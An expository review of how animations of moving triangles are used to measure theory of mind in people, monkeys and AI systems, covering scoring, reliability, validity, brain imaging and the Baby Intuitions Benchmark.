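Control clips should match the social ones in speed, rotation, contact and distance, so that none of these reveals which clips are social. Researchers often match only some of them. *Aberrant functioning of the theory-of-mind network in children and adolescents with autism* describes the three kinds of Frith–Happé clip as similar in overall speed, changes of orientation and duration, which can be true even though their paths differ. In *DNA methylation of the oxytocin receptor gene predicts neural response*, the random shapes moved at the same average speed as the social ones but bounced along straight paths.

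Each of the four properties can mislead. Fast charges look like fighting, and two triangles that stay close together may look like friends. Contact led the neural network to classify two agents fighting over a ball as partners. Rotation was the physical feature that best predicted how accurately people rated Schuster and colleagues' clips. If triangles turn more in the social clips than in the controls, someone who notices only the turning will seem to understand the story.

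A control could combine the red triangle's path from one clip with the blue triangle's path from another. Each triangle would keep its speed and rotation, but they would no longer respond to each other. The experimenter would have to choose pairs that touched about as often, and stayed about as far apart, as in the original clips. The timing would still differ, because an interaction consists partly of coming close and touching at the right moments.

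Simulations make such matching easier, but they can introduce new clues. In the chase experiments, the pursuer was always the slower circle, so people might have identified it by its speed. Varrier and colleagues therefore made the lowest of the seven steps a pair of circles that wandered independently but had the same difference in top speed. Because this difference was the same at every step, it can't explain why people got better at identifying the pursuer as the chase became more direct.

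A test also needs several clips of each story. With only one, an experimenter can't tell whether a viewer has trouble understanding coaxing or just that film. The standard Frith–Happé set has one clip per story, and Schuster and colleagues note that films from one designer or a small team cover a narrow range of movement. Their set had 36 to 44 clips for each word. Viewers rated the mental clips less accurately than the clips of following and fighting, whereas in most earlier studies healthy adults had done at least as well on the mental clips. The greater variety may have revealed a real difference in difficulty, although the words and the scoring also differed from those in earlier studies.

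Instructions and labels should be neutral, because they can supply the mental states that the viewer is supposed to infer. Keith Oatley and Nicola Yuill found in 1985 that people described more mental states when a film of moving shapes had a title like "Jealous Lover". In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, the experimenters introduced the Frith–Happé triangles to 42 Chilean students as people, "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y", while 46 students watched them as plain figures. The students who were given the names produced higher-scoring descriptions of the random and goal-directed clips, but not of the theory-of-mind clips, so the names reduced the difference between the control clips and the theory-of-mind clips.

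In the same experiments, replacing the triangles with stick figures that moved in the same way raised intentionality scores for the random clips but lowered them for the theory-of-mind clips. Increasing the stick figures' apparent speed lowered the scores for the random and goal-directed clips.

Researchers also give participants different instructions for the Frith–Happé clips. In the five studies that the Chilean team compared, average intentionality scores for the theory-of-mind clips ranged from 2.73 to 3.80 out of 5. Differences in instructions, participants or both may explain some of this variation. One of the studies compared three sets of instructions and found no significant effect, but it had only 10 or 11 people per group and could easily have missed one.

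Clips should be ambiguous enough that people differ, but not so ambiguous that they guess. In a large brain-imaging dataset, 892 people gave definite answers about both a coaxing clip and a billiard-ball clip. All but six called the first social, and all but 16 called the second non-social. Two of these people picked at random would have only about a 1% chance of disagreeing about the coaxing clip, so it reveals almost nothing about how they differ. Viewers who guessed at random would disagree half the time, the maximum, but their answers would be equally uninformative. Showing similar clips again can distinguish guessing from a stable tendency, as the retest after ten weeks did for the chases.

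An experimenter who changes one parameter at a time can see which feature changed people's answers, but she still has to account for side effects. For example, making a chase more direct also shortens the distance between the circles.

### Three answers for one clip

Many viewers saw one clip in the same dataset as social, although it was labelled random. The dataset comes from the Human Connectome Project, a study of brain connections, in which 1,049 healthy adults watched ten 20-second clips during brain scans. The project's scientists labelled five clips mental and five random. Seven clips showed red and blue triangles, and the other three showed more varied figures. After each clip, viewers pressed a button to report that the interaction was mental, that it was random, or that they were unsure.

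In *Seeing Social*, Varrier and Finn (2022) reanalysed these data using viewers' own reports instead of the labels. The most ambiguous random clip showed four circles, a triangle and a long rectangle. Of the 777 people in the analysis who gave a definite answer, 107 called it social and 670 called it non-social.

If the label is the correct answer, those 107 people were wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Neural Responses to the Perception of Social Interactions*, scored people's accuracy on the same task and found that men scored higher than women. Varrier and Finn chose not to calculate d′ because on this task it would measure conformity to the experimenters' labels. On that view, the men may only have agreed with the labels more often.

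Scoring by the majority's answer gives the same result for this clip, because 86% of definite answers were non-social. The majority disagreed with the maker on other clips, including many PHASE clips first labelled neutral and one of the goal-directed triangle clips. The majority's answer shows what people usually see in a clip, but scoring by it can't detect a mistake that most people make. It also penalizes a viewer who notices a deception the maker included but most people missed.

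This clip comes from a set of handmade films, so there is no simulated goal to check answers against. If a program had moved the shapes at random, anyone who reported a goal would be wrong about the cause, though not necessarily unreasonable. In the earlier example of a shape between two goals, a drifting shape takes five steps in a row towards B once in 32 tries, and an observer who sees this should be fairly confident that the shape has a goal, even though it has none. A simulated goal is the best standard for whether a viewer got the cause right, but the clip must contain enough evidence for the viewer to find it.

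### What the brain scans add

Varrier and Finn divided the brain into 268 regions and tested whether viewers' reports or the experimenters' labels better explained the activity in each one. The reports did clearly better in 44 regions and the labels in 11, with no clear difference in the other 213. Most reports agreed with the labels, so the comparison depended on the minority that didn't.

They also compared people who called the ambiguous clip social with those who called it non-social. Everyone watched the same clip, so what was on the screen could not explain any difference in brain activity. In 70 regions, activity was higher for social reports both in this comparison and in two others that used more clips. This is good evidence that the two groups processed the clip differently, although some of the difference could reflect how closely they paid attention. It doesn't show which group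 was right, since a convincing illusion would also affect brain activity.

Viewers had a slight overall tendency to report social interactions. Of the answers other than "unsure", 52.9% were social, although only half the clips had the mental label. Part of this excess comes from leaving out the "unsure" answers, which were more common for random clips (9.4%) than for mental ones (2.7%). Even if every definite answer had matched its clip's label, the social share would have been about 51.8%. Varrier and Finn regard the hesitation as a sign of the same tendency, since people seemed reluctant to say that nothing social was happening.

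Emily Finn told The Transmitter that answers can be more or less typical, but "who is to say what is correct or incorrect". In the later chase experiments, she and her colleagues treated each person's report as the truth for that person on that trial. This makes sense for studying what people experience, but it can't work for a test of ability because nobody could give a wrong answer. A test maker could instead score accuracy only on clips where the maker's aim or the simulated goal matches what most viewers see, and use the disputed clips to measure how readily people see intention.

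### When viewers and animators move alike

A viewer can also miss the intended answer because the maker conveyed it in an unfamiliar way. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) tested this with clips made by autistic and non-autistic adults. The makers used magnets under a table to move a large red card triangle and a small blue one across it. They had about 30 seconds to represent each of four words: coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising.

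Before each performance, the makers explained what they were going to do. Non-autistic people understood both groups' explanations equally well. So if viewers understood one group's clips better, the reason is more likely to be the movements than the ideas behind them.

A camera above the table recorded 25 frames per second, and a program located each triangle in every frame. The distance a triangle moves between frames gives its speed, the change in speed gives its acceleration, and the change in acceleration gives its jerk. For example, a triangle with speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 over four frames has a steady acceleration of 2 and no jerk. With speeds of 2, 6, 4 and 8, the average speed is the same, but the acceleration goes from 4 to −2 and back to 4, a change of 6 each time. Edey and colleagues smoothed out measurement errors, removed frames with almost no movement, and averaged the size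 of the jerk over the rest.

The autistic makers' clips had more jerk on average, but did not differ significantly in speed or acceleration. Several months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults watched 48 of the clips, half from each group of makers, and nobody saw their own. After each clip, they rated how well it showed each of the four words, from 1 to 50. Their accuracy was their rating for the intended word minus their average rating for the other three. Someone who gave a mocking clip 30 for mocking and 15, 20 and 25 for the other words would score 10.

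Non-autistic viewers were more accurate with clips by non-autistic makers than with clips by autistic makers, by an estimated 1.2 to 4.5 points. Autistic viewers did about equally well with both sets, and the two groups of viewers did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The clips were hard for everyone. Out of a possible 49 points, viewers averaged 7.1 on the non-autistic makers' clips and 5.5 on the autistic makers' clips. The effect of the makers' group differed between the two groups of viewers, but this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

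Edey and colleagues suggest that people better understand movements that resemble their own. But they compared groups and did not measure how closely each viewer's movements matched those of the person who made the animation. The autistic participants' animations might have been harder for any viewer to understand because they were jerky.

Schuster and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring both the jerk in a clip and how similar the clip was to the viewer's own. They adapted Gordon and Roemmele's application for a touchscreen that recorded the triangles' positions 133 times a second. Fifty-one volunteers used it to make 45-second clips of the five words. They had dropped "coaxing" because people in a pilot test found the word hard to understand, even with a dictionary. Schuster and colleagues removed 53 of the 255 clips for being too short or using too little of the screen,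 and analysed the other 202.

Another 37 people first made their own clip for each word and then rated 40 of the volunteers' clips, eight per word, chosen to range from slow to fast. They rated every clip for all five words, from 1 to 10, and the experimenters calculated accuracy as Edey and colleagues had. To measure similarity, they took the difference between the clip's average jerk and the average jerk in the viewer's own clip of the same word:

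jerk difference = | jerk in the clip − jerk in the viewer's own clip |

A small difference means that the viewer and the animator moved the triangles with similar jerkiness.

An increase of one standard deviation in jerk lowered accuracy by about 1.0 point for the mental clips and raised it by about 0.6 points for the following and fighting clips, mainly because jerky fights were easier to recognise. Similarity had a smaller effect. For the mental clips, accuracy fell by about 0.4 points for each standard deviation of jerk difference (plausible range almost zero to 0.7), and differences in acceleration and rotation had effects of about the same size. For following and fighting, the estimated effects of all three differences were close to zero.

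When Schuster and colleagues analysed the mental words separately, the benefit of similar jerk was clear only for mocking. The estimates for seducing and surprising were in the opposite direction but too uncertain to show a real effect. Differences in jerk and acceleration were so closely related that the experimenters could not include both in one model. The results support some advantage for viewers who move like the animator, but not a general rule that jerk similarity helps people recognise mental states.

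The advantage could come from simulation, if people understand a movement partly by representing how they would make it themselves. It could also come from shared conventions. Someone who knows how people usually depict mocking may both make a typical clip and recognise other typical clips, without using her own movements to interpret them. The experiment can't rule this out. Everyone also made their own clips first, which may have influenced how they saw the others. Most participants were young women at one university.

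If similarity matters for either reason, a test that uses only one graphic artist's clips partly measures how similarly the viewer and the artist would move the triangles. This is a particular concern when the viewers are autistic.

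## Whether the scores measure theory of mind in people

Several things besides poor theory of mind could lower a viewer's score, including an unfamiliar style of movement. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is named for. Researchers can't check it directly because they have no independent measurement of a person's theory of mind to compare with the score. Instead, they check whether the scores show the patterns they would expect if the test worked. People who have trouble understanding others should score lower than people who don't. Someone who does well on one clip should tend to do well on the rest, on other tests of theory of mind, and in dealing with people. Watching the clips should also activate the same brain regions as other mentalising tasks.

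### Autistic and non-autistic viewers

Psychologists have long associated autism with difficulty in mentalising, so autistic people were among the first to take the test. In 2002 Fulvia Castelli, Francesca Happé, Chris Frith and Uta Frith showed the Frith–Happé animations to ten autistic and ten non-autistic adults. The two groups described the random and goal-directed clips about equally accurately, but the autistic adults gave fewer and less accurate mental-state descriptions of the theory-of-mind clips. One answer that counted as inappropriate for the coaxing clip was "The two triangles are obviously angry with each other – they are fighting". The viewer attributed a mental state to the triangles, but not the one in the script.

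In *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people with reading minds?*, Wilson (2021) calculates that the autistic and non-autistic groups' average scores for the theory-of-mind clips were 5.75 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically differ from their group's average. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen autistic person would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic person about once in 40,000 tries. Ten people per group are too few to establish such an extreme difference, and later studies have found much smaller differences.

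Wilson combined the results of 33 papers, with 1,530 autistic and 1,569 non-autistic participants. The scores were appropriateness ratings or, in the multiple-choice version, the number of clips that people classified correctly. These are the gaps between the groups after an adjustment for differences in verbal ability:

| Clips | Gap in standard deviations | Plausible range | Chance that a random autistic person outscores a random non-autistic person |
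|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 40% |
| Goal-directed | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 40% |
| Theory-of-mind | 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.74 | 33% |

The last column again assumes that scores follow bell curves, and 50% would mean no difference. Autistic people scored lower than others on all three kinds of clip, and the gap was largest on the theory-of-mind clips. Only the extra gap on those clips, 0.27 standard deviations, could be specific to mental states. Wilson concludes that autistic people have a reliable but modest difficulty with mentalising on this test, and that part of their lower score probably comes from more general differences in how they process information.

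Even the extra 0.27 may not be specific to mental states. Subtracting one gap from the other works only if both kinds of clip are equally good at separating people who differ in some general skill, such as turning a film into a story. If most people get the chase right and far fewer get the coaxing right, people who are weaker in that general skill could score lower mainly on the coaxing. The theory-of-mind clips do seem harder, since the Danish adolescents described them less accurately than the goal-directed clips.

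The published gaps are probably also too large. Small studies tended to find bigger differences than large ones, which suggests that small studies that found no difference often went unpublished. When Wilson estimated what an infinitely large study would find, the gap for the goal-directed clips fell to 0.20 and the theory-of-mind clips added another 0.23. A modest average gap would also appear if some autistic people had serious trouble with mentalising and the rest had none. Wilson cites a large analysis that found difficulties only in some subgroups.

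Results from other theory-of-mind tests have replicated less well than those from the animations. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, compared early results with later attempts to repeat them. On the Strange Stories test, in which people explain why a character lied, joked or spoke ironically, the gap between autistic and non-autistic people fell from 1.70 standard deviations to 0.23, and the later result was also consistent with no gap. On a task in which children put pictures in order to make a story about intentions, the gap fell from 1.71 to 0.04. The gap on the animations also shrank but did not disappear. It is still far too small to support the claim that all autistic people lack a theory of mind, which is the claim Gernsbacher and Yergeau mainly argue against.

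### Language, perception and unfamiliar movement

Autism is defined partly by difficulties with communication, so any test with spoken answers may put autistic people at a disadvantage. Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that this problem affects most theory-of-mind tests. In a false-belief task, for example, a child has to say where a character will look for a marble that somebody moved while the character was away. In one study, children's comprehension of spoken language accounted for nearly half the variation in their scores on such tasks. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also point out that people who describe the triangles don't know that the scorer gives credit for mental-state words.

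Their figures on language come from other tests, and Wilson still found a gap on the animations after adjusting for verbal ability. That adjustment answers only part of the objection, because a vocabulary test measures which words a person knows, while scores on the animations also depend on which words she chooses to describe what happened. If word choice explained the whole gap, the gap should disappear in the multiple-choice version. It was about 0.15 standard deviations smaller there, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

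Differences in perception could explain why autistic people also score lower on the control clips. In a separate meta-analysis that Wilson cites, autistic people did slightly worse at tasks such as judging the overall direction of many moving dots or recognising the movements of a living body. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations, almost the same as for the random and goal-directed clips. The difficulty could instead arise later, when viewers combine the movements into one story. Among almost 200 autistic and non-autistic adults, scores for the control clips and the theory-of-mind clips correlated at 0.66, so many of the same abilities seem to help people describe both chasing and coaxing. Both explanations account better for the gap found on all the clips than for the extra gap on the theory-of-mind clips.

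Unfamiliar movement might explain that extra gap, because recognizing mocking or coaxing can depend on subtle details of how the animator moves the triangles. In the experiment with autistic and non-autistic animators, non-autistic viewers understood clips by non-autistic people better than clips by autistic people, while autistic viewers did about equally well with both. If unfamiliar movement held autistic viewers back, they should have done better with clips by autistic people. The explanation is plausible, but so far the evidence supports it better for why non-autistic viewers do worse with autistic people's clips than for why autistic viewers score lower.

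### When gaze and descriptions disagree

People with schizophrenia also tend to score low, so a low score is not specific to autism. In *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance*, Roux, Smith and colleagues (2016) investigated whether people with schizophrenia have trouble noticing the triangles' intentions or describing them. They showed the 12 clips to 29 people with schizophrenia and 29 without it, recorded their eye movements, and asked them to describe each clip afterwards.

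The patients with schizophrenia described the goal-directed and theory-of-mind clips less accurately than the other group and attributed fewer intentions to the triangles. They described the random clips as well as the other group did, and their answers were about as long. They also did not see more intentions in the random clips, which counts against a common suggestion that people with schizophrenia attribute too many intentions to others, at least on this test.

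The eye movements gave a different result. Roux and colleagues measured how long people's eyes rested in one place before moving on, and how much of the time they looked at either triangle. In both groups, both measures rose from the random clips to the goal-directed clips and again to the theory-of-mind clips, and the increases did not differ significantly between the groups. Roux and colleagues conclude that the patients' fast, automatic mentalising was intact and that only their ability to reflect on it and report it was impaired.

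This conclusion depends on what makes people look longer at a triangle. In earlier work, Roux and colleagues found that the triangles' motion fully explained the difference in eye movements between the goal-directed and theory-of-mind clips, but not the difference between the random clips and the other two kinds. The eye movements are therefore reasonable evidence that patients distinguished purposeful triangles from drifting ones, but no evidence that they noticed one triangle coaxing the other.

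If gaze and descriptions both measured mentalising, people who scored high on one should have tended to score high on the other, but the only significant correlation was in the comparison group, for the goal-directed clips. With 29 people in a group, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected.

The low verbal scores also have several possible explanations. The patients produced as many words but mentioned fewer actions, perhaps because they repeated themselves or described what the triangles looked like. They also did worse on a separate task that required them to use context to choose a response. Their worse performance on that task accounted for most of their lower intentionality scores on the theory-of-mind clips, but not for their lower accuracy.

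Fuchs, Silveira and colleagues (2024) also found low verbal scores in *Two Sides of Theory of Mind*, which compared 24 people with paranoid schizophrenia, half of them in an acute phase, with 12 healthy people. The patients attributed mental states to the shapes less often in the theory-of-mind condition, and their descriptions were less appropriate. Neither study shows that schizophrenia and autism lower the score for the same reason.

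### How consistent the scores are

A test can separate two groups fairly well on average without being good at ranking the people within either, because ranking also requires each person's score to be reasonably stable. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2023) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures with adults who had no clinical condition. Ten of the studies used the Frith–Happé animations. Researchers developed these animations, like most of the 75 measures, to compare groups.

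The animations are at least hard enough for adults' scores to differ. The average appropriateness score was 65% of the maximum, with averages in individual studies ranging from 41% to 76%. By contrast, on about half the measures for which Yeung and colleagues could calculate an average, people scored so close to the maximum that there was little room for their scores to differ. The multiple-choice categories for the animations can be easier, as they were for the Danish adolescents.

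Only one of the ten studies reported how consistently people scored across the clips. It used Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of clips, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Cronbach's alpha was 0.80, above the usual minimum of 0.70. But a test with many parts can reach 0.80 even if its parts are only weakly related. With 12 clips, an average correlation of 0.25 between clips is enough. Alpha also doesn't show what the clips have in common. Talkative viewers who like mental-state words may score well on clip after clip, which would raise alpha just as a consistent ability to mentalise would.

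Four studies found that different scorers gave similar scores to the same descriptions. None of the ten studies tested the same people twice, so they don't show whether someone who scores low today would score low again next month. This is a serious gap because researchers usually treat theory of mind as a stable ability.

### Agreement with other tests and with everyday life

A theory-of-mind test should also correlate with other theory-of-mind tests, but the two relevant studies that Yeung and colleagues found both counted against the animations. For example, scores on the animations correlated at only 0.12 to 0.17 with the Adult Theory of Mind test, which uses videos of social situations. People averaged 87% on that test, so their scores had little room to differ, which could have weakened the correlation. But the same test correlated at 0.50 with Strange Stories, which suggests that the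 high scores were not the only problem.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau list several more samples, of 80 to 178 people, in which scores on the animations did not correlate significantly with Strange Stories. They report the same result for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people choose a word for the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. In a sample of 100, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so these studies could have missed a weak one.

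They could not have missed a strong one. Random errors in two tests reduce the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Yeung and colleagues give an average alpha of 0.68 for both Strange Stories and the Eyes test. If the animations have a reliability of 0.80 and measure the same ability as one of those tests, the observed correlation should be about √(0.80 × 0.68), or 0.74. Unreliable scores alone therefore can't explain the results. Adults also score very high on Strange Stories, which could lower the correlation further, but some samples consisted of autistic children or adolescents, who are less likely to find the stories too easy.

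Gernsbacher and Yergeau conclude that theory of mind lacks construct validity as a single ability. For instance, the average correlation between Strange Stories and the Eyes test is only 0.09 across 27 samples. Yeung and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between tests in adults without a clinical condition. In their review, 63 of the 93 correlations between theory-of-mind tests reached their threshold of 0.19, but that threshold was low, and they counted only the highest correlation when a study reported several for the same pair of tests.

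Both Wilson and Yeung and colleagues reply that theory of mind may consist of several skills. Working out why a triangle blocks a door might have little to do with recognising sarcasm or reading a facial expression. Some of the tests may also measure something other than theory of mind. The Eyes test, for example, may mainly measure how well people recognise emotions, in which case a low correlation with it is weak evidence about whether the animations measure theory of mind.

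If this reply is right, a score on the animations can still be a valid measure of something narrower, such as interpreting movement as social interaction, but not of a person's theory of mind in general. The reply also predicts, as Yeung and colleagues explain, that tests of the same skill should agree closely and that tests of different skills should still correlate to some extent, since otherwise there would be no reason to group the skills under one name. Studies of children and adolescents have found a common factor linking the different skills. Nobody had yet done the same analysis with adults.

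Yeung and colleagues do not list a correlation between the animations and Klin's film task, which would be a natural place to look for close agreement because both use moving shapes. A multiple-choice version of Klin's task correlated at 0.33 with the Eyes test and at 0.12 with a test of understanding hints. Each figure comes from a single study.

There is even less evidence on how the scores relate to everyday life. Yeung and colleagues found no study that tested whether scores on the animations predict how well adults without a diagnosis get on with others. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite dozens of cases in which theory-of-mind tests failed to predict social skills, empathy or autistic traits, but most involved tests other than the animations. Fuchs and colleagues cite research in which scores on moving-shape tasks did correlate with people's everyday functioning and with other theory-of-mind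 tests. There are too few results on the animations themselves to conclude either that the scores are unrelated to social life or that they are a useful guide to it.

### What brain activity adds

Wilson considers brain imaging the strongest argument that the animations measure mentalising. This evidence began with a 2000 experiment by Castelli, in which six healthy adults watched the clips in a PET scanner, which uses a radioactive tracer to show which parts of the brain are most active. Four areas were more active when the clips prompted people to attribute mental states: the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear; parts of the lower temporal lobe, including its tip; and a visual area at the back of the brain. Later studies, including one with 394 participants, have repeatedly found activity in a similar network,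 which partly overlaps with the one that other mentalising tasks activate.

The weak point is inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Castelli notes that earlier studies had found activity in the same areas when people monitored themselves or watched living things move. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve mentalising and 40% of tasks that don't. If a researcher initially gives mentalising a 50% probability, seeing the region become active should raise that to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, by Bayes' rule. Activity in a region that always responded during mentalising would still be weak evidence of it if the region often responded at other times.

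Some of the extra brain activity during theory-of-mind clips may be a response to movement, because the triangles move differently in those clips than in the random ones. In *Neural Foundations for Understanding Social and Mechanical Concepts*, Martin and Weisberg made a closer comparison, between shapes that people interpreted as interacting socially and shapes they interpreted as working mechanically. According to Fuchs and colleagues, the social clips activated the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, and the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex. But Martin and Weisberg also acknowledge a dispute over how far such patterns reflect the concepts people use. The reanalysis of the Human Connectome Project compared people who had interpreted the same clip differently, so the movement was identical, but their attention may have differed.

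A direct comparison with false-belief stories gives less support for the idea that both tests measure a single ability. Bownds (2007), in *different takes on social brain*, reproduces the summary of an experiment in which people took both kinds of test. The stories mainly activated the temporoparietal junction, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and an area further back along the midline. The animations activated almost the full length of the superior temporal sulcus and areas of the frontal and parietal lobes. If overlapping activity is evidence that two tests measure the same thing, this result is evidence that they don't. However, the tests also differ in ways unrelated to minds, since people have to understand sentences in one and follow moving objects in the other.

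Studies of clinical groups have the same problem. In the study with 394 participants, autistic and non-autistic people did not differ on average in how strongly the theory-of-mind clips activated the mentalising network. Their descriptions of the clips did not differ overall either, as Wilson notes, so the scans cannot show why autistic people score lower in other studies. If the descriptions had differed, the scans could have meant that autistic people mentalise normally while watching and that the difference arises when they describe the clip.

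Fuchs and colleagues did find that patients with schizophrenia had less activity than healthy people in the medial prefrontal cortex and more in the temporoparietal junction. The researchers interpret the lower activity as a sign of too little mentalising and the higher activity as a sign of attributing too much. The higher activity could also mean that the patients had to work harder to interpret the same clip. The scans can't show which explanation is right, and the patients' descriptions of the theory-of-mind clips contained fewer mental states than usual.

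### Monkeys watching triangles

Monkeys can't describe the clips, so researchers measure their gaze and brain activity instead, which avoids the problem of language. People's eyes rest longer in one place during theory-of-mind clips, and these fixations tend to be longer when people's descriptions score higher for intentionality. Some researchers therefore treat fixation length as a nonverbal measure of mentalising.

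An eye-tracking study of six rhesus monkeys found no sign of the human pattern. The monkeys' fixations were longest during the goal-directed clips, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the amount of visual motion. Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*, then tested marmosets, small South American monkeys that live in families and share the care of their young. Eleven marmosets and 11 people watched all 12 clips, each cut to 19.5 seconds.

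| Average fixation, in milliseconds | Random | Goal-directed | Theory-of-mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 308 | 280 | 433 |
| Marmosets | 236 | 220 | 234 |

By this measure the marmosets, like the rhesus monkeys, did not respond to the theory-of-mind clips as people do. But the share of time the marmosets spent looking at the large red triangle was 13 percentage points higher during those clips than during the goal-directed or random ones. For people it was 23 points higher than during the goal-directed clips and 31 points higher than during the random ones. Neither marmosets nor people looked significantly more at the blue triangle.

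Dureux and colleagues also scanned six marmosets and ten people while they watched the theory-of-mind and random clips. In both species, many brain areas, including parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, were more active during the theory-of-mind clips. An earlier scanning study of macaques, the group that includes rhesus monkeys, had found no difference between the two kinds of clip. Dureux and colleagues suggest that shared care of the young may have made marmosets and humans more sensitive to social cues, but they stress that marmosets need not attribute mental states as people do.

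The scans by Dureux and colleagues show why activity in one brain region is not enough to identify mentalising. In the marmosets, the theory-of-mind clips produced more activity than the random ones in the medial prefrontal cortex, one of the areas that Castelli identified, but in the ten people they did not. Judged by that region alone, the marmosets were mentalising and the people weren't. It is more likely, as Dureux and colleagues suggest, that the human sample was too small or that the task differed from earlier ones. The theory-of-mind clips also produced more activity in the earliest visual areas of both species, as you would expect if the two kinds of clip differed in movement as well as in meaning.

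An animal's gaze can show that it tells two kinds of clip apart. An experimenter would first have to rule out an effect of the movement itself to show that the animal does so by considering what the triangles want or think. For example, the triangles in the theory-of-mind clips spend less time moving, and an eye can rest longer on something that keeps still. The rhesus monkeys' failure is also hard to interpret. They watched the screen only about 30% of the time, and they may not recognize mocking and seducing as humans do them. A monkey could also understand what other monkeys want without treating a triangle as another monkey.

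### What a low or high score says about one person

To describe the coaxing clip as intended, a viewer has to follow the triangles, connect their movements into a story, think of persuasion, consider it worth mentioning, and put it in words the scorer recognises. A low appropriateness score shows that at least one of these steps went wrong, but not which one. The score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the viewer lacks theory of mind, or even that her theory of mind is weak.

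Her other answers can narrow the possibilities. If she also described the fight and the chase badly, her difficulty probably isn't specific to mental states. If she chooses "mental interaction" and the right feelings from a list afterward, she may have understood more than she said, although the list could also have given her the idea. A low intentionality score with a normal appropriateness score for the same clips would suggest that she understands the stories but says little about them.

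Her score is also imprecise. With a reliability of 0.80, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so someone who scores one standard deviation below average could have a true score close to the average. Such a score is only weak evidence that she is autistic. Given the gap of 0.62 standard deviations that Wilson found, the score is about 1.5 times as common among autistic people as among others. If 2% of the population is autistic, it would raise the probability that she is autistic from 2% to about 3%.

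High appropriateness scores on several different stories are good evidence that a viewer can attribute mental states to others from movement alone, at least when she is asked to describe a film. She is unlikely to say that the red triangle is trying to talk the blue one into going outside unless she understands persuasion and can connect it with what she sees. A high intentionality score by itself shows only that she readily uses mental-state words, and she could classify many of the clips correctly by noticing how straight the paths are.

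A high appropriateness score doesn't show how well a person would manage in a conversation, where nobody prompts them to interpret anything and they have a second or two to respond instead of 40. Klin had the same doubt about earlier tests when he developed his film task. None of the studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed had checked whether adults who do well on the triangle animations get on better with people.

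## Machine tests that score predictions and choices

Infants can't describe what they see, so developmental psychologists show them an event and measure how surprised they seem by what happens next. Researchers have adapted this method for AI systems and have also built tests in which a system picks one of two answers. Neither kind of test requires a description, so both avoid the scoring problems that arise when vision-language models describe the triangles freely, as in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*.

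Many of these tests derive from a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, which Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues describe in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021). Infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Infants who had learned only the movement should have looked longer at the reach to the right, because that movement was new. Their looking suggests that they took the ball to be the goal.

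In 1995 Gergely, Csibra and colleagues ran a similar test with a detour. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped. Infants who had instead seen the small circle take needless detours from the start formed no expectation either way.

Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. It works because the ending that conflicts with the goal also looks the most familiar, so an observer who relies on appearances should be surprised by the one that fits the goal.

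### Surprise as a number

A model has no looking time, so experimenters calculate its surprise from its predictions. If it predicts a path or the next frame of a video, surprise is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens. If it gives probabilities, a standard measure is:

surprise = −ln P(what happened | everything shown before)

Surprise is 0 for an event the model was certain would happen, and it rises as the probability the model gave the event falls. The experimenter calculates surprise for both endings and counts the pair as correct if the unexpected ending has the higher value. Accuracy is the percentage of correct pairs, and a model that guesses gets 50%.

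Suppose a circle goes to a blue square on the left eight times and never to the red square on the right. The squares then swap places. One simple way to estimate the probability of the same choice again is to add 1 to the number of times the circle has made it and 2 to the total number of choices, which gives 9/10, or 0.9. The surprise then depends on what the observer thinks the circle was choosing:

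| Observer's assumption | Circle goes right, to blue (expected) | Circle goes left, to red (unexpected) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers an object | 0.11 | 2.30 | Correct |
| It prefers a place | 2.30 | 0.11 | Wrong |

Over many such pairs, an observer who tracks objects would score close to 100%, and one who tracks places would score close to 0%. An observer who always predicts the nearer square would score about 50%, if the layouts vary enough. A low score can therefore show which mistake a model is making. A high score is a weaker guide to how sure the model is, because only the order of the two probabilities counts. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would score the same as 0.9 and 0.1.

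### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned Woodward's task, the detour task and three others into computer-generated films of simple shapes moving around a grid. The other three concern whether a new agent shares the first agent's preference, what an agent does when walls surround its favourite object, and whether fetching a key is a goal or only a means of opening a barrier. Each episode has eight familiarisation clips and a test clip.

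The training set contains 28,000 episodes, all with expected endings, and presents the necessary skills separately. In some episodes, an agent crosses the grid to reach a single object. In others, it repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. Woodward's task combines these skills because the agent has to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers.

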